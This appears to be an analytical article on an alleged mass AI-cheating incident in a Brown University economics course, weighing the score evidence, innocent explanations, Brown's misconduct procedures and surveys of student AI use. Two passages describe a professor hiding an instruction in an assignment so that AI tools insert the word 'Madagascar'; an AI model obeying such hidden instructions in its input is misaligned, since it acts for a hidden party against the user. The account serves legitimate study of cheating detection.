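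That exercise works because the students have seen the patient and know some medicine. Serrano could do something similar by handing out ChatGPT's roundabout proof and asking students for the short one. This might work in a seminar, but it would fail as a take-home exam because students could ask an AI for the short proof too.

The advice to test what AI can't do has the same problem. The committee cites a 2024 book by José Bowen and C. Edward Watson, who argued that chatbots routinely produce work worth a C and that teachers should change what they expect from students in response. Serrano set a harder exam than usual, and 40 students got perfect scores. In an undergraduate course on proofs, there may no longer be questions that good students can answer and AI can't. If so, teachers of such courses would have to change the conditions of the exam rather than make the questions harder.

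### What Brown's committee says about cheating

The committee's proposed rules are stricter than its critics suggest. By default, Brown would treat help from AI like help from another person. A student may ask a classmate to quiz them before an exam, for instance, but paying a service to solve a take-home exam problem is "completely unacceptable". By that standard, the cheating Serrano alleges would clearly be unacceptable too. Professors could set stricter or looser rules, so his closed-book rule would stand.

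The committee also wants Brown to amend its academic codes to deal with AI and to enforce "bright lines" against misuse. It says the amended codes should answer questions such as whether a text is still in a student's own words after AI has improved the grammar, and whether ideas are the student's own if they came from brainstorming with AI.

The passage that drew the most anger is the last of the committee's ten principles, "De-emphasize punishment". In it, the committee advises the university to avoid highly restrictive and punitive rules, arguing that nobody can check with complete accuracy whether a student has used AI and that norms will probably change. The committee adds that moving beyond punishment would let people talk openly. Elsewhere it cites research suggesting that punitive or unclear policies make students secretive and ashamed.

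Coyne, writing on Why Evolution Is True, takes this as a sign that Brown is going easier on students after the scandal. He suspects that the university sees them as victims or as customers who have paid for good grades, but he gives no evidence for either motive. The committee delivered its full draft in February, before Serrano's midterm, so this passage was probably not a response to the scandal, although the committee took further comments during the spring and could have changed it. Coyne also believes that the committee wants to relax bans on AI, but the committee leaves professors free to impose them.

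He would do better to attack the reasoning. No method of catching cheats is completely accurate, so the committee's first argument would count against punishing almost any kind of cheating. The committee also says little about how Brown could enforce bright lines while playing down punishment.

It relies heavily on persuasion instead. It argues that teachers can appeal to students' fear for their own learning, since so many have that fear. Its own figures cast some doubt on this, because 78% of the undergraduates who used AI every day said they were concerned about reduced long-term learning. Daily use isn't cheating, but these students show that people can worry about using AI and still keep using it.

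The committee makes a stronger case when it asks for clearer rules. In The Brown Daily Herald's *University report finds split AI adoption patterns, concerns of risks* (2026), Nick Burleson, a computer engineering student, describes professors who each had a different policy. "Nobody has a clue of what to do," he said. Such confusion could explain a good deal of AI misuse in ordinary coursework, but not in ECON 1170, where the exam was closed-book and so clearly ruled out ChatGPT.

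Serrano is less critical of the committee than Coyne. He told The Brown Daily Herald that the committee had done "a decent job" and that universities need to understand AI properly and build it into the curriculum.

Doyle has since set up a larger committee to continue the work. According to Brown University's *Committees and Reports*, it will develop a framework for a university-wide policy and draft sample rules that professors can put in their 2026–27 syllabuses. Professors don't have to adopt the sample rules, so for now the rules may still differ between Burleson's classes.

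## How much cheating the exam scores show

Serrano told Svrluga that it was "basically impossible" to explain his data without massive cheating. His evidence is what students wrote on the midterm and how the class scored on both exams. He is almost certainly right about the class as a whole, but the evidence for how many students cheated is much weaker.

### The proof that resembled ChatGPT's

A small example shows how a direct proof differs from a proof by contradiction. A direct proof that the sum of two even numbers is even starts from the fact that an even number is twice some whole number, so we can write the two numbers as 2a and 2b. Their sum is 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number and therefore even.

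A proof by contradiction would instead suppose that two even numbers, 2a and 2b, have an odd sum. Then 2a + 2b = 2c + 1 for some whole number c, so 2(a + b − c) = 1. That would make 1 even, which is impossible, so the sum must be even. This proof is also correct, but it is less direct.

Gioino reports that ChatGPT's detour appeared in dozens of exams.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often honest students would take the same detour. Nobody knows that rate, because Serrano wrote the question for this exam, but it may not be low. Social choice theory is best known for impossibility results, such as Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. A natural way to prove such a result is to suppose that the method exists and derive a contradiction, so students in this course probably saw the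 technique often.

Suppose that 43 of the 86 students used ChatGPT and all copied its proof by contradiction. If 5% of the 43 honest students also used contradiction, that is about two people, so nearly everyone who wrote such a proof cheated. If 40% did, that is about 17 people, so more than a quarter of the 60 students who wrote such a proof are innocent.

Serrano also told Pascual that some answers contained unusual passages that matched ChatGPT's. An honest student might well choose proof by contradiction, but would be much less likely to take the same odd steps.

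OECD's *Mississippi Professor Uncovers Widespread Student Cheating via AI Detection Trick* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, describes how Jason Gibson of Alcorn State University avoided mistaking coincidence for cheating. In a midterm assignment, he hid an instruction that made AI tools include the word "Madagascar" in their answers, where it made no sense. He caught 32 of his 35 students. Honest students could have had a reason to write a proof by contradiction, but they had no reason to write "Madagascar".

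### Study partners with the same answers

AI alone doesn't explain well why students who often studied together turned in identical exams. If each had asked ChatGPT separately, strangers' exams should match about as often as friends'. Serrano noticed the matches among friends, which suggests that they shared answers, unless he compared only friends' exams.

The points lost on the same questions could be another sign of this. Shared mistakes are usually better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because correct proofs tend to look alike and there are many ways to go wrong. But two students can lose points on the same question without making the same mistake. If one question was much harder than the others, many honest students would have lost points on it. Serrano also told The Brown Daily Herald that the exams were "absolutely identical", which is stronger evidence if he meant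 that their wording was the same.

Shared answers also make AI users harder to count. If four friends hand in the same solution, one of them may have got it from ChatGPT and the others copied it, or the best student in the group may have solved the problem without AI. All four broke the rules of a closed-book exam either way, so many more students could have cheated than used ChatGPT.

### Who left, and what the averages compare

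Of the 40 students with perfect midterm scores, 22 (55%) left before the final, compared with five of the other 46 (11%). If perfect scorers had been no more likely to leave than their classmates, a split this uneven would occur by chance in about one in 90,000 classes.

It is also the opposite of what usually happens, since students tend to drop a course after a bad midterm. Someone who can write correct proofs under unfamiliar assumptions should expect a decent mark on the final, so an honest student with a perfect score had good reason to stay. Nearly all of the other 46 students stayed, even though they had averaged about 92.5 and Serrano's plan to void the midterm threatened their scores too.

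The fall was almost as large for the 59 students who took both exams. Their average fell by about 46 points, from about 95 on the midterm, assuming that among the students who left, the five without perfect scores averaged between 90 and 95. Three of the 59 scored zero on the final, perhaps because they gave up. Without them, the average on the final was about 51.

AI may not account for the whole fall in scores from the midterm to the final. The 59 students averaged 10 to 30 points higher on the midterm than earlier classes, whose averages ranged from 65 to 85, and at least 16 points lower on the final than any earlier class. Cheating directly explains the high midterm scores, but part of the fall comes from the low final scores, which midterm cheating doesn't fully explain because a student who cheats in March can still study before the final. The Next Web overlooks this when it concludes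 that half the apparent knowledge disappears along with the AI.

### Other explanations

Several innocent explanations could account for part of the evidence.

| Explanation | Very high midterm | Proofs like ChatGPT's | Record low final | Perfect scorers leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time on the midterm | Partly | No | No | No |
| Different or harder material on the final | No | No | Yes | No |
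| Weaker students than usual | No | No | Yes | No |
| Distress about classrooms | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Less study after a high midterm | No | No | Partly | No |
| Widespread cheating on the midterm | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Extra time is the best innocent explanation for the midterm scores. Students with practically no time limit can abandon a bad approach and try another. Serrano had never given a take-home exam before, so nobody knows what an honest class would have scored on this one. But a three-hour limit can't easily explain the largest drops. Aftermath's *How AI Is Ruining Education, In One Handy Chart* (2026) cites one student who went from 100 to 19 and another from 100 to 16.5. A student who could write perfect proofs, however slowly, should score higher than that in three hours.

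The material's effect on the scores is harder to judge. A final usually covers topics that the midterm did not, and this one may have been unusually difficult. Serrano was also in an awkward position because he had told the class how he expected it to do on an exam he was responsible for setting. Nothing suggests that he made the final harder on purpose, and he lowered the pass mark afterwards. Another economist could check the exam's difficulty by comparing it with earlier finals.

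Weaker students could have pulled down the average on the final. The course usually attracts up to 30 strong students, and the take-home format may have attracted many who would not otherwise have taken it. If 30 of the 59 were the usual kind of student and averaged 70 on the final, the other 29 must have averaged about 26. Yet those 29 must have averaged at least 89 on the midterm, even if each of the 30 stronger students scored 100 on it.

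Some students had good reason to be distressed about sitting in a classroom, which could explain some of the absences and very low scores, perhaps including the zeros. But distress doesn't explain why perfect scorers left five times as often as the others, unless the distressed students were also the best at proofs.

Students may also have studied less because they had done so well on the midterm, though that would have been a strange choice after Serrano told them he expected to void it.

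Several of these things could have happened at once, and together they could explain the low final scores without any cheating. But they would not explain the midterm scores. The weaker or less prepared the students were, the more surprising it is that they averaged 95 on an unusually hard midterm.

Eduardo Backhoff, a psychologist who specialises in educational assessment, used a similar process of elimination on suspicious results from the 2026 entrance exam at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), the first it had held online. Mexico News Daily's *Inside the massive cheating scandal shaking UNAM, Mexico’s top university* quotes his argument that either the exams had been easier, the students had been smarter or they had cheated, and that only cheating was plausible. The first two explanations are even less plausible in Serrano's class, because he had made the midterm harder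 and the final showed that the class wasn't unusually strong. Backhoff's list leaves out extra time, which is the main innocent explanation left for the midterm at Brown. Extra time would have to explain how a class that scored a record low on the final had scored a record high on the midterm.

Serrano had a second exam for comparison, but Princeton student Pranjal Modi had only one when he began to suspect cheating in an advanced class in operations research and financial engineering. He told Princeton Alumni Weekly, for its article *What’s Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?*, that the average on the first take-home exam was "kind of crazy" for such a difficult course. He may be right, but an easy exam or a strong class could also produce a high average.

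### Why the missing link between the scores proves little

The chart of individual scores persuaded many readers partly because students' midterm scores were a poor guide to how they did on the final exam. Coyne wrote on Why Evolution Is True that there didn't appear to be any correlation between the two.

The lack of correlation is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks, because the midterm had a ceiling effect. So many scores were at or near the maximum that the exam could no longer separate strong students from weaker ones. Of the 59 students who took the final, 18 had scored exactly 100 on the midterm. If an honest class took a very easy test, everyone might score between 95 and 100, with the differences coming from careless slips. Those slips wouldn't predict who does well on a hard final, so the correlation would be close to zero even though nobody cheated.

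A standard formula gives a rough idea of how large this effect can be. Suppose two exams normally have a correlation of r, but the scores on the first are bunched together, so that their spread is only a fraction u of the usual one. The correlation then falls to:

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the correlation (r) between two exams is normally 0.74, which is realistic for exams in the same course, it drops to about 0.34 when the midterm scores have a third of their usual spread. The formula applies to a group selected for its narrow range of scores, so it is only a rough guide to an exam with a ceiling.

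A reader of Coyne's blog found no correlation between midterm and final scores among all the students. To reduce the ceiling effect, the reader then left out all the 100s, along with two low scores, and found a correlation of 0.38. Among the 39 or so students who remained, those with higher midterm scores tended to do better on the final. This may be because more of them had done their own work. But leaving out the 100s also removes the worst of the ceiling effect, so an honest class might show the same increase. With so few students, the true correlation could be anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.6.

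The number of perfect scores is more suspicious than the lack of correlation. Serrano made the exam harder than usual to challenge his best students, yet almost half the class got full marks.

### Unsupervised exams before ChatGPT

A few years ago there was good evidence that unsupervised exams could measure what students had learned. *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning* (Chan and Ahn, 2023) covers 1,998 students in 18 courses, from introductory statistics to veterinary pathology, at a large public university in the American Midwest. The pandemic closed the classrooms halfway through the spring 2020 semester, so the same students took supervised exams in person and then unsupervised ones online.

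Students who did well in person generally did well online too. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.59, and it was positive in every course. Chan and Ahn also collected scores from nine of the courses in semesters when all the exams were in person. The correlation between the first and second halves of those semesters was 0.74, which they treat as the highest one could reasonably expect. In 2020 the correlation for the same nine courses was 0.63, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Average scores rose by only about 5% when the exams moved online.

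Chan and Ahn also looked for a pattern that cheating might leave. If the weakest students cheated most and gained by it, their online scores would depend less on how they had done in person, and a graph of the two sets of scores would flatten out at the lower end. They found no such flattening and concluded that cheating was either uncommon or not much help, though they couldn't rule out that practically everyone cheated. They suggested that students who feel the need to cheat often don't know the material well enough to benefit from a textbook or the internet. SciTechDaily reported that both kept giving online exams, even in classes they taught in person.

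Generative AI has since removed that obstacle. A student using a textbook in an exam must find the right page, understand it and apply it to a new problem, while a student with a chatbot only has to paste in the question. Serrano's students also had almost unlimited time, whereas the online exams in the 2020 study lasted about 80 minutes on average.

The study is therefore good evidence about the period before ChatGPT but poor evidence about 2026. Chan and Ahn warned in 2023 that the correlation would be weaker in later exams if cheating became more common, and that tools such as ChatGPT gave teachers reason to rethink online assessment. A useful repeat would compare the same students' supervised and unsupervised scores in many courses, now that they have current AI models. The ECON 1170 scores can't substitute for this comparison because they come from one class and its midterm had a ceiling.

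### From suspicious scores to a number of cheats

El País reported that at least 50 students had cheated, and The Next Web attributes that count to Serrano. Some people who saw the chart gave higher estimates. TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams* argues that only two of the 59 students probably worked without AI. A Slashdot reader estimated that about 85 of 89 students had cheated, using the mistaken class size from El País.

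In *AI, Accommodations, and Assessment Integrity*, an open letter to his fellow law professors at Emory University, Sag calls the case a "natural experiment" and picks out three students whose scores stayed moderately close. A natural experiment is an event that happens to change conditions roughly as a researcher would, ideally changing only one. In Serrano's class, the supervision, the time limit and probably the material all changed at once.

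Many honest students would get quite different scores on two exams, so a drop in score doesn't by itself show that a student cheated. Suppose the scores on each exam have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points, and the correlation between the exams is 0.74, as in Chan and Ahn's in-person semesters. Even if the exams are equally hard, about 35% of honest students will have scores more than 10 points apart. If the final is 20 points harder, more than 80% will. So although only two of Serrano's students came within 10% of their midterm score, the other 57 didn't necessarily cheat.

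A steady score doesn't prove that a student was honest either. The student who went from 95.5 to 95 clearly knew the material, but could still have checked the midterm answers with ChatGPT. Student 22, who scored 55 on the midterm and 59 on the final, is probably the one most likely to have been honest, since a cheater would normally score higher than 55. Sag points out that this student would have had the worst midterm score in the class if Serrano had let the midterm count.

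The midterm average offers another way to estimate how many students cheated. If every cheat scored 100 and the honest students averaged h, a class average of 96 means that the share of cheats was (96 − h) / (100 − h).

| Assumed average of honest students | Share of the class who cheated | Approximate number out of 86 |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 89% | 76 |
| 85 | 73% | 63 |
| 90 | 60% | 52 |
| 95 | 20% | 17 |

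These figures are minimums, because some cheaters probably scored less than 100, and it takes more cheaters with lower scores to raise the average by the same amount. If the honest students averaged 92 or less, at least half the class cheated. No earlier class had averaged more than 85, although those classes took the exam in person.

Serrano's figure of 50 cheats is quite reasonable, since it fits an average of about 90 among the honest students. But nobody knows what they actually averaged. Strong students have less to gain by cheating, so the honest students may have been unusually good, and unlimited time would have helped them further. If they averaged 95, as few as 17 cheats could have produced the class average. That seems too low, given that dozens of exams contained ChatGPT's convoluted argument. Most of the class probably cheated, but we can't tell from the scores whether the number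 was 40, 50 or 70.

### What would settle it

The midterm scripts would help most in estimating how much cheating there was. Someone who didn't know the students' names could compare each script with several ChatGPT answers to the same question, since the model can answer differently each time. The same person could check whether friends' scripts matched each other more often than strangers' did. Exams from before ChatGPT would show how often Serrano's students used proof by contradiction when a direct proof was available.

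Serrano's old grade records would also be useful, because they would show how far individual students used to fall between the midterm and the final. He has published only the range of class averages. If drops of 40 points were fairly common, this year's chart is weaker evidence of cheating, but if they hardly ever happened, it is very hard to explain so many of them innocently.

Another approach is to test the students again. One Slashdot reader suggested giving the same exam at home and then in class, so that different material couldn't explain a drop in scores. A fall from 100 to 20 on questions a student had already answered would be suspicious. Another reader proposed a three-minute oral test for each student on the material in the written exam, which would take a little over four hours for 86 students.

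Some teachers already use oral exams this way. Hammer, who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, forbids AI in writing assignments but tells her students she can't enforce the ban. She told Fortune (2026) that defending a paper face to face will probably be "a very stressful situation" for anyone who didn't write it. She says her main aim is to keep students from losing skills, but the conversation can also show who did the work.

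Correal (2026) reports in *Did 75,000 Students Cheat on a College-Entrance Exam in Mexico?* that UNAM ordered every applicant who had passed the online test to take a new exam. This lets the university choose its students without first working out who cheated.

A new exam is less useful for finding out what happened on the old one, because students who cheated may have since learned the material and honest students may have forgotten it. Serrano would have learned most from an oral test in March, when students who had found a proof themselves a few days earlier could still have explained it.

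## Whether a university can act without proof against each student

Oral tests in March would also have given Serrano the separate evidence about each student that Brown later asked him for. Instead he reported the class as a whole, and he and the university disagree about whether that was enough to act on.

### The complaint and Brown's reply

Serrano first sent his evidence to the dean of the college and the provost, neither of whom initially responded, according to Gioino. In May he submitted the scores to the Standing Committee on the Academic Code, the elected, faculty-led body that investigates alleged violations and sets penalties. He received no response, according to Whitford's report as quoted on Why Evolution Is True. After he went public in late June, the committee asked him, through his department chair, to file a separate complaint against each student he suspected, with copies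 of their exams.

Gioino, however, reports that after Serrano went to the committee, he did get a note calling the incident "a wake-up call". Both reports could be true if, as Pascual suggests, the dean had said nothing until Serrano took the case to the committee, and the note arrived then. It probably came from the dean, while the committee stayed silent. Pascual also says Brown's president never replied, while Gioino says it was the provost.

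Serrano called the response "meek". Brown's spokesman, Brian Clark, answered that the procedure is the same for one student or several. He said that "multiple academic leaders" had told Serrano how to pursue the allegations formally, and that Serrano had not given the committee the details it needed. Clark didn't say when those leaders contacted Serrano. If it was only after the El País article, Clark's statement and Serrano's complaint about the silence in May could both be true.

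Serrano continued to criticise Brown in an op-ed in The Free Press on 12 July, which Fox News summarised. He believes Brown would have done nothing if he hadn't gone public, according to KFBK News Radio's *Ivy League Professor Slams University Over AI Cheating Scandal Response* (2026). He also suspects a financial motive, telling Pascual that Brown gets generous donations from very wealthy families whose children often study there, so "the kids always get the benefit of the doubt". He said he had seen this before but gave no examples. Brown's request for copies of the exams is weak evidence of favouritism, because its rules had required them for years.

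In mid-July, Svrluga reported that Brown was looking into what happened in the class. On 20 August, Brown University (2026) published an interview with the provost, Francis Doyle, and Michael Littman, the associate provost for AI. Littman said the committee was still handling the reports it receives, but neither man mentioned Serrano's class. No outcome appears to have become public since.

### How an accusation becomes a finding

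Brown University's *The Academic Code* (2022), whose text dates from 2012, requires a professor who suspects cheating on an exam to supply a copy of the exam, state the specific grounds for the charge and explain how the suspicion arose. An academic dean then decides whether the case needs a hearing, with help from expert witnesses if necessary.

The Brown Daily Herald's *Guilty or not guilty* (2025) describes how this works in practice. Love Wallace, the dean who screens allegations, first asks whether the alleged behaviour would break the code if it happened. Wallace then tells the student about the allegation, invites them to discuss it, and may withdraw it after hearing their side. Students with no earlier violations can accept responsibility without a hearing. If they do, the professor chooses the penalty, from a warning to no credit for the course, and the student completes a project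 reflecting on what they did.

A dean and two professors decide the case at a hearing. The student can dispute the evidence, bring and question witnesses, and decline to answer questions, but can't bring a lawyer. To find a violation, the panel must conclude that the student more likely than not broke the code. This standard, called "preponderance of the evidence," requires much less proof than the "beyond reasonable doubt" standard used in criminal courts.

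Penalties range from a reprimand to expulsion, and the consequences can last for years. Students must report any action against them when they apply to law school, medical school or other graduate programmes, even if they consider the offence minor. If the panel decides that a student did nothing wrong, Brown destroys the case materials, apart from the original exam. But if it finds the evidence insufficient either way, the committee keeps the materials in a confidential file, so an innocent student has something to lose even if the charge fails.

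The code requires students to answer exam questions from their own memory and ability, and it lists collaboration on a take-home exam as cheating. Littman said in August that it is very difficult to hold students to an unstated standard for AI use, but this difficulty does not apply to a closed-book exam.

### What evidence about a group can prove

Suppose 80% of a group of 50 students cheated and nobody knows which ones. If the university punished the whole group, it would punish 40 students who cheated and 10 who were innocent.

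Brown's standard of proof, "more likely than not", doesn't obviously rule this out, since each student in the group is 80% likely to have cheated. Legal theorists call this problem the gatecrasher paradox, after an imaginary rodeo where 1,000 people fill the seats but only 499 have paid. Any given spectator probably got in without paying, yet most people would think it unjust to hold one liable on that evidence alone.

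One reason not to punish students because most of their class cheated is that an honest student can't answer the charge. They can explain a proof or describe how they found it, but they can't change what their classmates did. Punishing everyone also fails to deter cheating, because students can't avoid the penalty by being honest.

Group evidence still matters because it affects how strongly a suspicious exam suggests that the student cheated. For example, ChatGPT's odd steps might appear in half of the exams by students who cheated and a tenth of the exams by students who didn't.

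| Invented group of 50, of whom 40 cheated | Cheats punished | Innocent students punished | Cheats who escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish everyone | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Punish students whose exams contain the odd steps | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Punish nobody | 0 | 0 | 40 |

In this group, a student who wrote the odd steps is about 95% likely to have cheated. In an ordinary class where 5% of students cheat, a student who wrote the same steps would be only about 21% likely to have cheated, and the panel should clear them. So Serrano's class statistics were worth sending to the committee, but the committee also needed the exams.

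### A class accused by mistake

A 2023 case shows what can go wrong when a professor is sure that every student cheated. Jared Mumm, who taught at Texas A&M University–Commerce, pasted his students' final papers into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. When the answer was yes, he gave the whole class an incomplete (Gizmodo, *A Professor Flunks an Entire Class, Saying All the Students Used ChatGPT*). Fortune (2023) reported that most of the class was later exonerated.

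Mumm's method could not have worked because ChatGPT had no record of what it had written for other users, so its answer was only a plausible-sounding guess. Serrano instead compared ChatGPT's proofs with his students', and another economist could repeat that comparison. He also had a second set of scores. But the Texas case shows why a university should want to look at each student's work even when the professor has no doubts.

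Software built to detect AI text isn't a safe substitute. Clay Shirky, a vice provost at New York University, wrote in 2025 that such tools produce too many false positives to be reliable, according to Fortune (2025). Sag, the Emory law professor, would rather toss a coin than run a detector on a single piece of work, because he wouldn't think he had learned anything from the coin. He notes that OpenAI shut down its own detector after six months because of its low accuracy.

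Sag does think that detectors can reveal something about a whole cohort. Suppose a detector flags 70% of AI-written exams and 5% of honest ones. In a class of 86, it would flag about four exams if nobody cheated and about 37 if 50 students did. A professor who saw 37 flags could be confident that many students had used AI. But if the detector flagged only four exams, reporting those students might mean accusing four innocent people.

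Brown's committee has no standard method for AI cases. Wallace told The Brown Daily Herald that it mainly looks for evidence that the student did the writing, such as signs of how the work developed, rather than proof that AI did it. Such evidence can also mislead. A student at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the Miami Herald that she faced accusations partly because the time stamps in her Google Docs files were close together. She said she had drafted her assignments in a notes app and pasted them in on the day they were due. The approach suits essays better than closed-book exams, where an honest student may have written a proof once and kept no draft.

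### The cost of proving every case

Serrano objects partly to the workload. He called it "ridiculous" to file 86 separate complaints, according to *Professors Became the AI Police* (Barton, 2026). Barton, a college student who spent the summer researching how universities are adopting AI, argues that misconduct procedures are based on the assumption that cheating is rare, so nobody has tried to streamline them. Professors receive no extra pay for reporting cheating and have to weigh their principles against their other duties. Barton suggests a dedicated academic integrity department.

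Brown wanted complaints only against the students Serrano suspected, so the figure of 86 is too high. But even 50 complaints would have added between a third and a half to the annual caseload, since between 100 and 145 students go through Brown's process in a year.

Wallace said in 2025 that the number of reported cases had stayed steady despite the spread of AI. AI may have only replaced older ways of cheating, but professors may also be reporting a smaller share of the cheating that occurs. Cheating may be going unreported at Princeton too, where 25% of seniors in arts and sciences and 37% of those in engineering admitted in 2025 to using a language model on an assignment that didn't allow it. Princeton Alumni Weekly compares this with only 14 findings of unauthorised material during in-person exams between 2020 and 2025. The comparison is loose, because a different committee handles assignments,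 but the magazine concludes that enforcement isn't keeping up with what students do.

Some cheating is also hard to prove even when it looks obvious. Amalia Culiuc, who teaches applied mathematics at Brown, told The Brown Daily Herald (2024) that there was "always some plausible deniability" when groups of friends gave exactly the same answer, because they said they had studied together. Serrano's students could say the same, but the excuse would be weaker, since studying together before an exam doesn't explain identical proofs of statements that nobody had seen before.

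For this reason Serrano could have started with a few strong cases. Ten complaints based on the identical exams and the passages that matched ChatGPT's would have been manageable, and nothing in the code prevents a professor from attaching the same account of the class to each one. A university can also handle a large number of cases, as Harvard did when it investigated about 125 students in 2012.

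Brown's request was reasonable but came unreasonably late. A reply in May explaining what the committee needed would have taken almost no effort. By July, the students had gone home for the summer and their memories of a March exam had faded. The code lets the committee hear cases against graduates, but delay makes it harder to establish what they did. Brown may still design a procedure for cases like this one, since the university says Wallace now sits on the follow-up AI committee.

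### Getting evidence from the students themselves

Friedman thinks Serrano could have decided whom to fail by asking students with suspiciously good midterms to explain some of their answers orally. Friedman concedes that this would have meant more work and that Brown might not have supported it. The code would also have been an obstacle, because it requires all suspected cheating to go to the dean. Serrano could have used the interviews as evidence in a complaint, or announced beforehand that every student would have to defend their midterm as part of the exam.

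Alex Poterack, a colleague in Serrano's department, had tried a different approach in spring 2023. During the final exam in his intermediate microeconomics course, he saw students talking and looking at each other's papers, and filmed them on his phone. He then emailed the class that anyone who confessed would get no credit for the course but face no further consequences, and that he would report anyone he had caught who didn't confess. Many students confessed, including some he hadn't caught. Others who were on the video did not, and he reported them to Wallace.

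The offer works through self-selection, because guilty students have more reason to accept it. Suppose a student rates losing credit as a loss of 10 points and a formal finding with a suspension as a loss of 30. That student will confess if they think the chance of being found guilty is above one in three. A student caught on video will probably think so, but an honest student probably won't.

Serrano had no video. If he had made the same offer based on the class average, an honest student might also have put the chance above one in three and confessed to be safe. He would have needed to look at the individual exams first. Poterack's bargain also fits poorly with the rule that all suspected cases go to the dean, which exists partly so that Brown can identify repeat offenders.

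Professors who prepare before an exam can get more than statistical evidence of mass cheating. Jason Gibson did this at Alcorn State University with the hidden "Madagascar" instruction recorded by the OECD, which gave him separate evidence against each student he caught. Serrano had not expected to need such a check.

### Who gained and who lost when Serrano voided the midterm

Serrano's actions required no proof against any individual student. If an answer key leaks, a professor can throw out the exam without knowing who read it, because the scores no longer measure what students know. The same argument justifies voiding the midterm, even if many students were honest. He also announced the rule before the final, so nobody could say he had invented it after seeing the results.

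The rule did have a collective element, because an honest student's midterm would count only if the whole class did roughly as well on the final, and no single student could do much about that. Serrano also left "roughly similar" undefined and judged it himself, though the averages were so far apart that it is hard to imagine a definition under which the midterm would have counted.

Its effect on each student is easy to work out. If the midterm was originally worth 30% of the course grade and that share moved to the final, the change in a student's course mark is:

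0.3 × (final score − midterm score)

| Student | Midterm | Final | Change in course mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 59 who took both | About 95 | 48.6 | About −14 |
| Top scorer on the final | About 95 | 95 | About 0 |
| Student 22 | 55 | 59 | About +1 |
| Invented honest student who works slowly | 95 | 65 | −9 |

Student 22, who had the low midterm score, gained more than that one point suggests. If both exams had counted at their original weights, this student would have averaged about 57.5, compared with about 66 for the class. On the final alone, the student was ten points above the average. Sag uses student 22 to argue that exams corrupted by AI seriously harm honest students, and voiding the midterm removed much of that harm.

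The change was most unfair to honest students who had done well with unlimited time, like the invented one in the last row, because they lost a score they had earned. It also made everyone's course mark depend more on a single three-hour exam. If luck typically moves an exam score by 10 points, it would move the course mark by about 6 points under the original weights and 8 under the new ones.

Students who had chosen the course for its promised take-home exams had a separate grievance, because Serrano changed the final after they had enrolled. Those who had hoped to cheat deserve no sympathy, but students who were afraid of classrooms after the shooting had relied on the promise, and now had to take the final in one or drop the course. Serrano could have partly kept his promise to them by examining them orally or in a small supervised room, but it isn't clear whether he offered to.

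Students who cheated and stayed in the course received a light penalty by the code's standards. For most offences, the code's mildest penalty is loss of credit for the exam, usually with a permanent entry in the student's internal file and a letter home. Serrano moved the midterm's weight to the final instead of giving zeros. A zero on the midterm would have lowered the course score of a student with an average final by about 15 points.

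The 18 students who dropped the course lost the time they had put into it, but voiding the midterm had no other effect on them. If many of them had cheated, as seems likely, they escaped any finding of misconduct. The number of students involved protected them. One student with a copied proof might have gone before the committee as usual, but when dozens cheated together, Serrano could restore the value of the grades without punishing any of them for dishonesty.

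## How common AI cheating is beyond this class

Surveys don't support many readers' view that ECON 1170 was typical of higher education. In the largest survey, about one in ten of the students who used AI admitted cheating with it, while Serrano thinks more than half of his class cheated on a single exam. But that survey dates from 2024, and any survey of cheating depends on students recognising that they cheated and admitting it.

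### The largest survey

Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley, Rene Kizilcec of Cornell and their colleagues published the study in the journal Science on 21 May 2026. They used a survey that a group of research universities runs, and more than 95,000 students at 20 public US universities responded. Maya Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for the University of California, reports that about two-thirds of the students had used generative AI and almost 40% used it at least once a month. At least 9% of those who used it had cheated with it, which would be about 6% of all the students.

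The cheating rate was 26% among students who used AI every day and 7% among those who used it monthly. Chirikov told Kapoor that nobody knows whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more.

The researchers asked about cheating indirectly, to make honest answers easier. One well-known way to do this is the list experiment. Half the students see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "I have used AI to cheat". Each student reports only how many of the statements are true, so nobody can tell who has confessed. If the first group averages 2.00 and the second 2.09, about 9% have cheated.

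An indirect question can't count students who don't realise they broke a rule, which is partly why Chirikov calls the estimates conservative. The students also answered in spring 2024, when AI was less capable and fewer people used it. Chirikov said the survey already feels like it's "from a past life".

Fewer students cheated with AI in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than in other subjects. This may be partly because chatbots were then better at essays than at proofs. If so, cheating may since have become as common in mathematical courses like Serrano's as it is elsewhere.

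Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, also looked for signs of AI use in grades, which don't depend on students admitting to it. This is probably the Berkeley working paper that Saunders cites. Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same study, reporting that grades rose mostly in writing and coding courses, and rose more where homework counted for more. We would expect this pattern if students were handing in AI's work. But grades also rise when students use AI with permission, so they can't be used to measure how many cheated.

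### Three percentages from the coverage of Brown

Gioino wrote that 47% of surveyed Harvard seniors admitted to cheating and that 57% of US college students use AI in their coursework every week. Svrluga wrote that 59% of teenagers think cheating with AI happens regularly at their school.

The Harvard figure comes from *The Graduating Class of 2024 by the numbers* (Zhao and Kim, 2024), a report on the student newspaper's annual survey of seniors. The 57% comes from Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits*, and the 59% comes from the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026).

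| Figure | Who answered | What they reported | What it doesn't measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | About 850 Harvard seniors, spring 2024 | Having cheated academically at some point while at Harvard | How much of the cheating involved AI |
| 57% | 3,801 US college students, October 2025 | Using AI in coursework at least weekly | Whether that use broke any rule |
| 59% | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, autumn 2025 | That students at their school, as far as they know, use chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often | How many students cheat |

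Gioino wrote in June 2026 that the Harvard seniors had admitted to cheating "just last week", but they had done so two years earlier. The mistake probably came from *47% of Harvard seniors admit to cheating* (Sarat, 2026), an essay that Fortune had republished six days before. Austin Sarat, who teaches at Amherst College, took the 47% figure from a student's opinion piece, which cited the 2024 survey.

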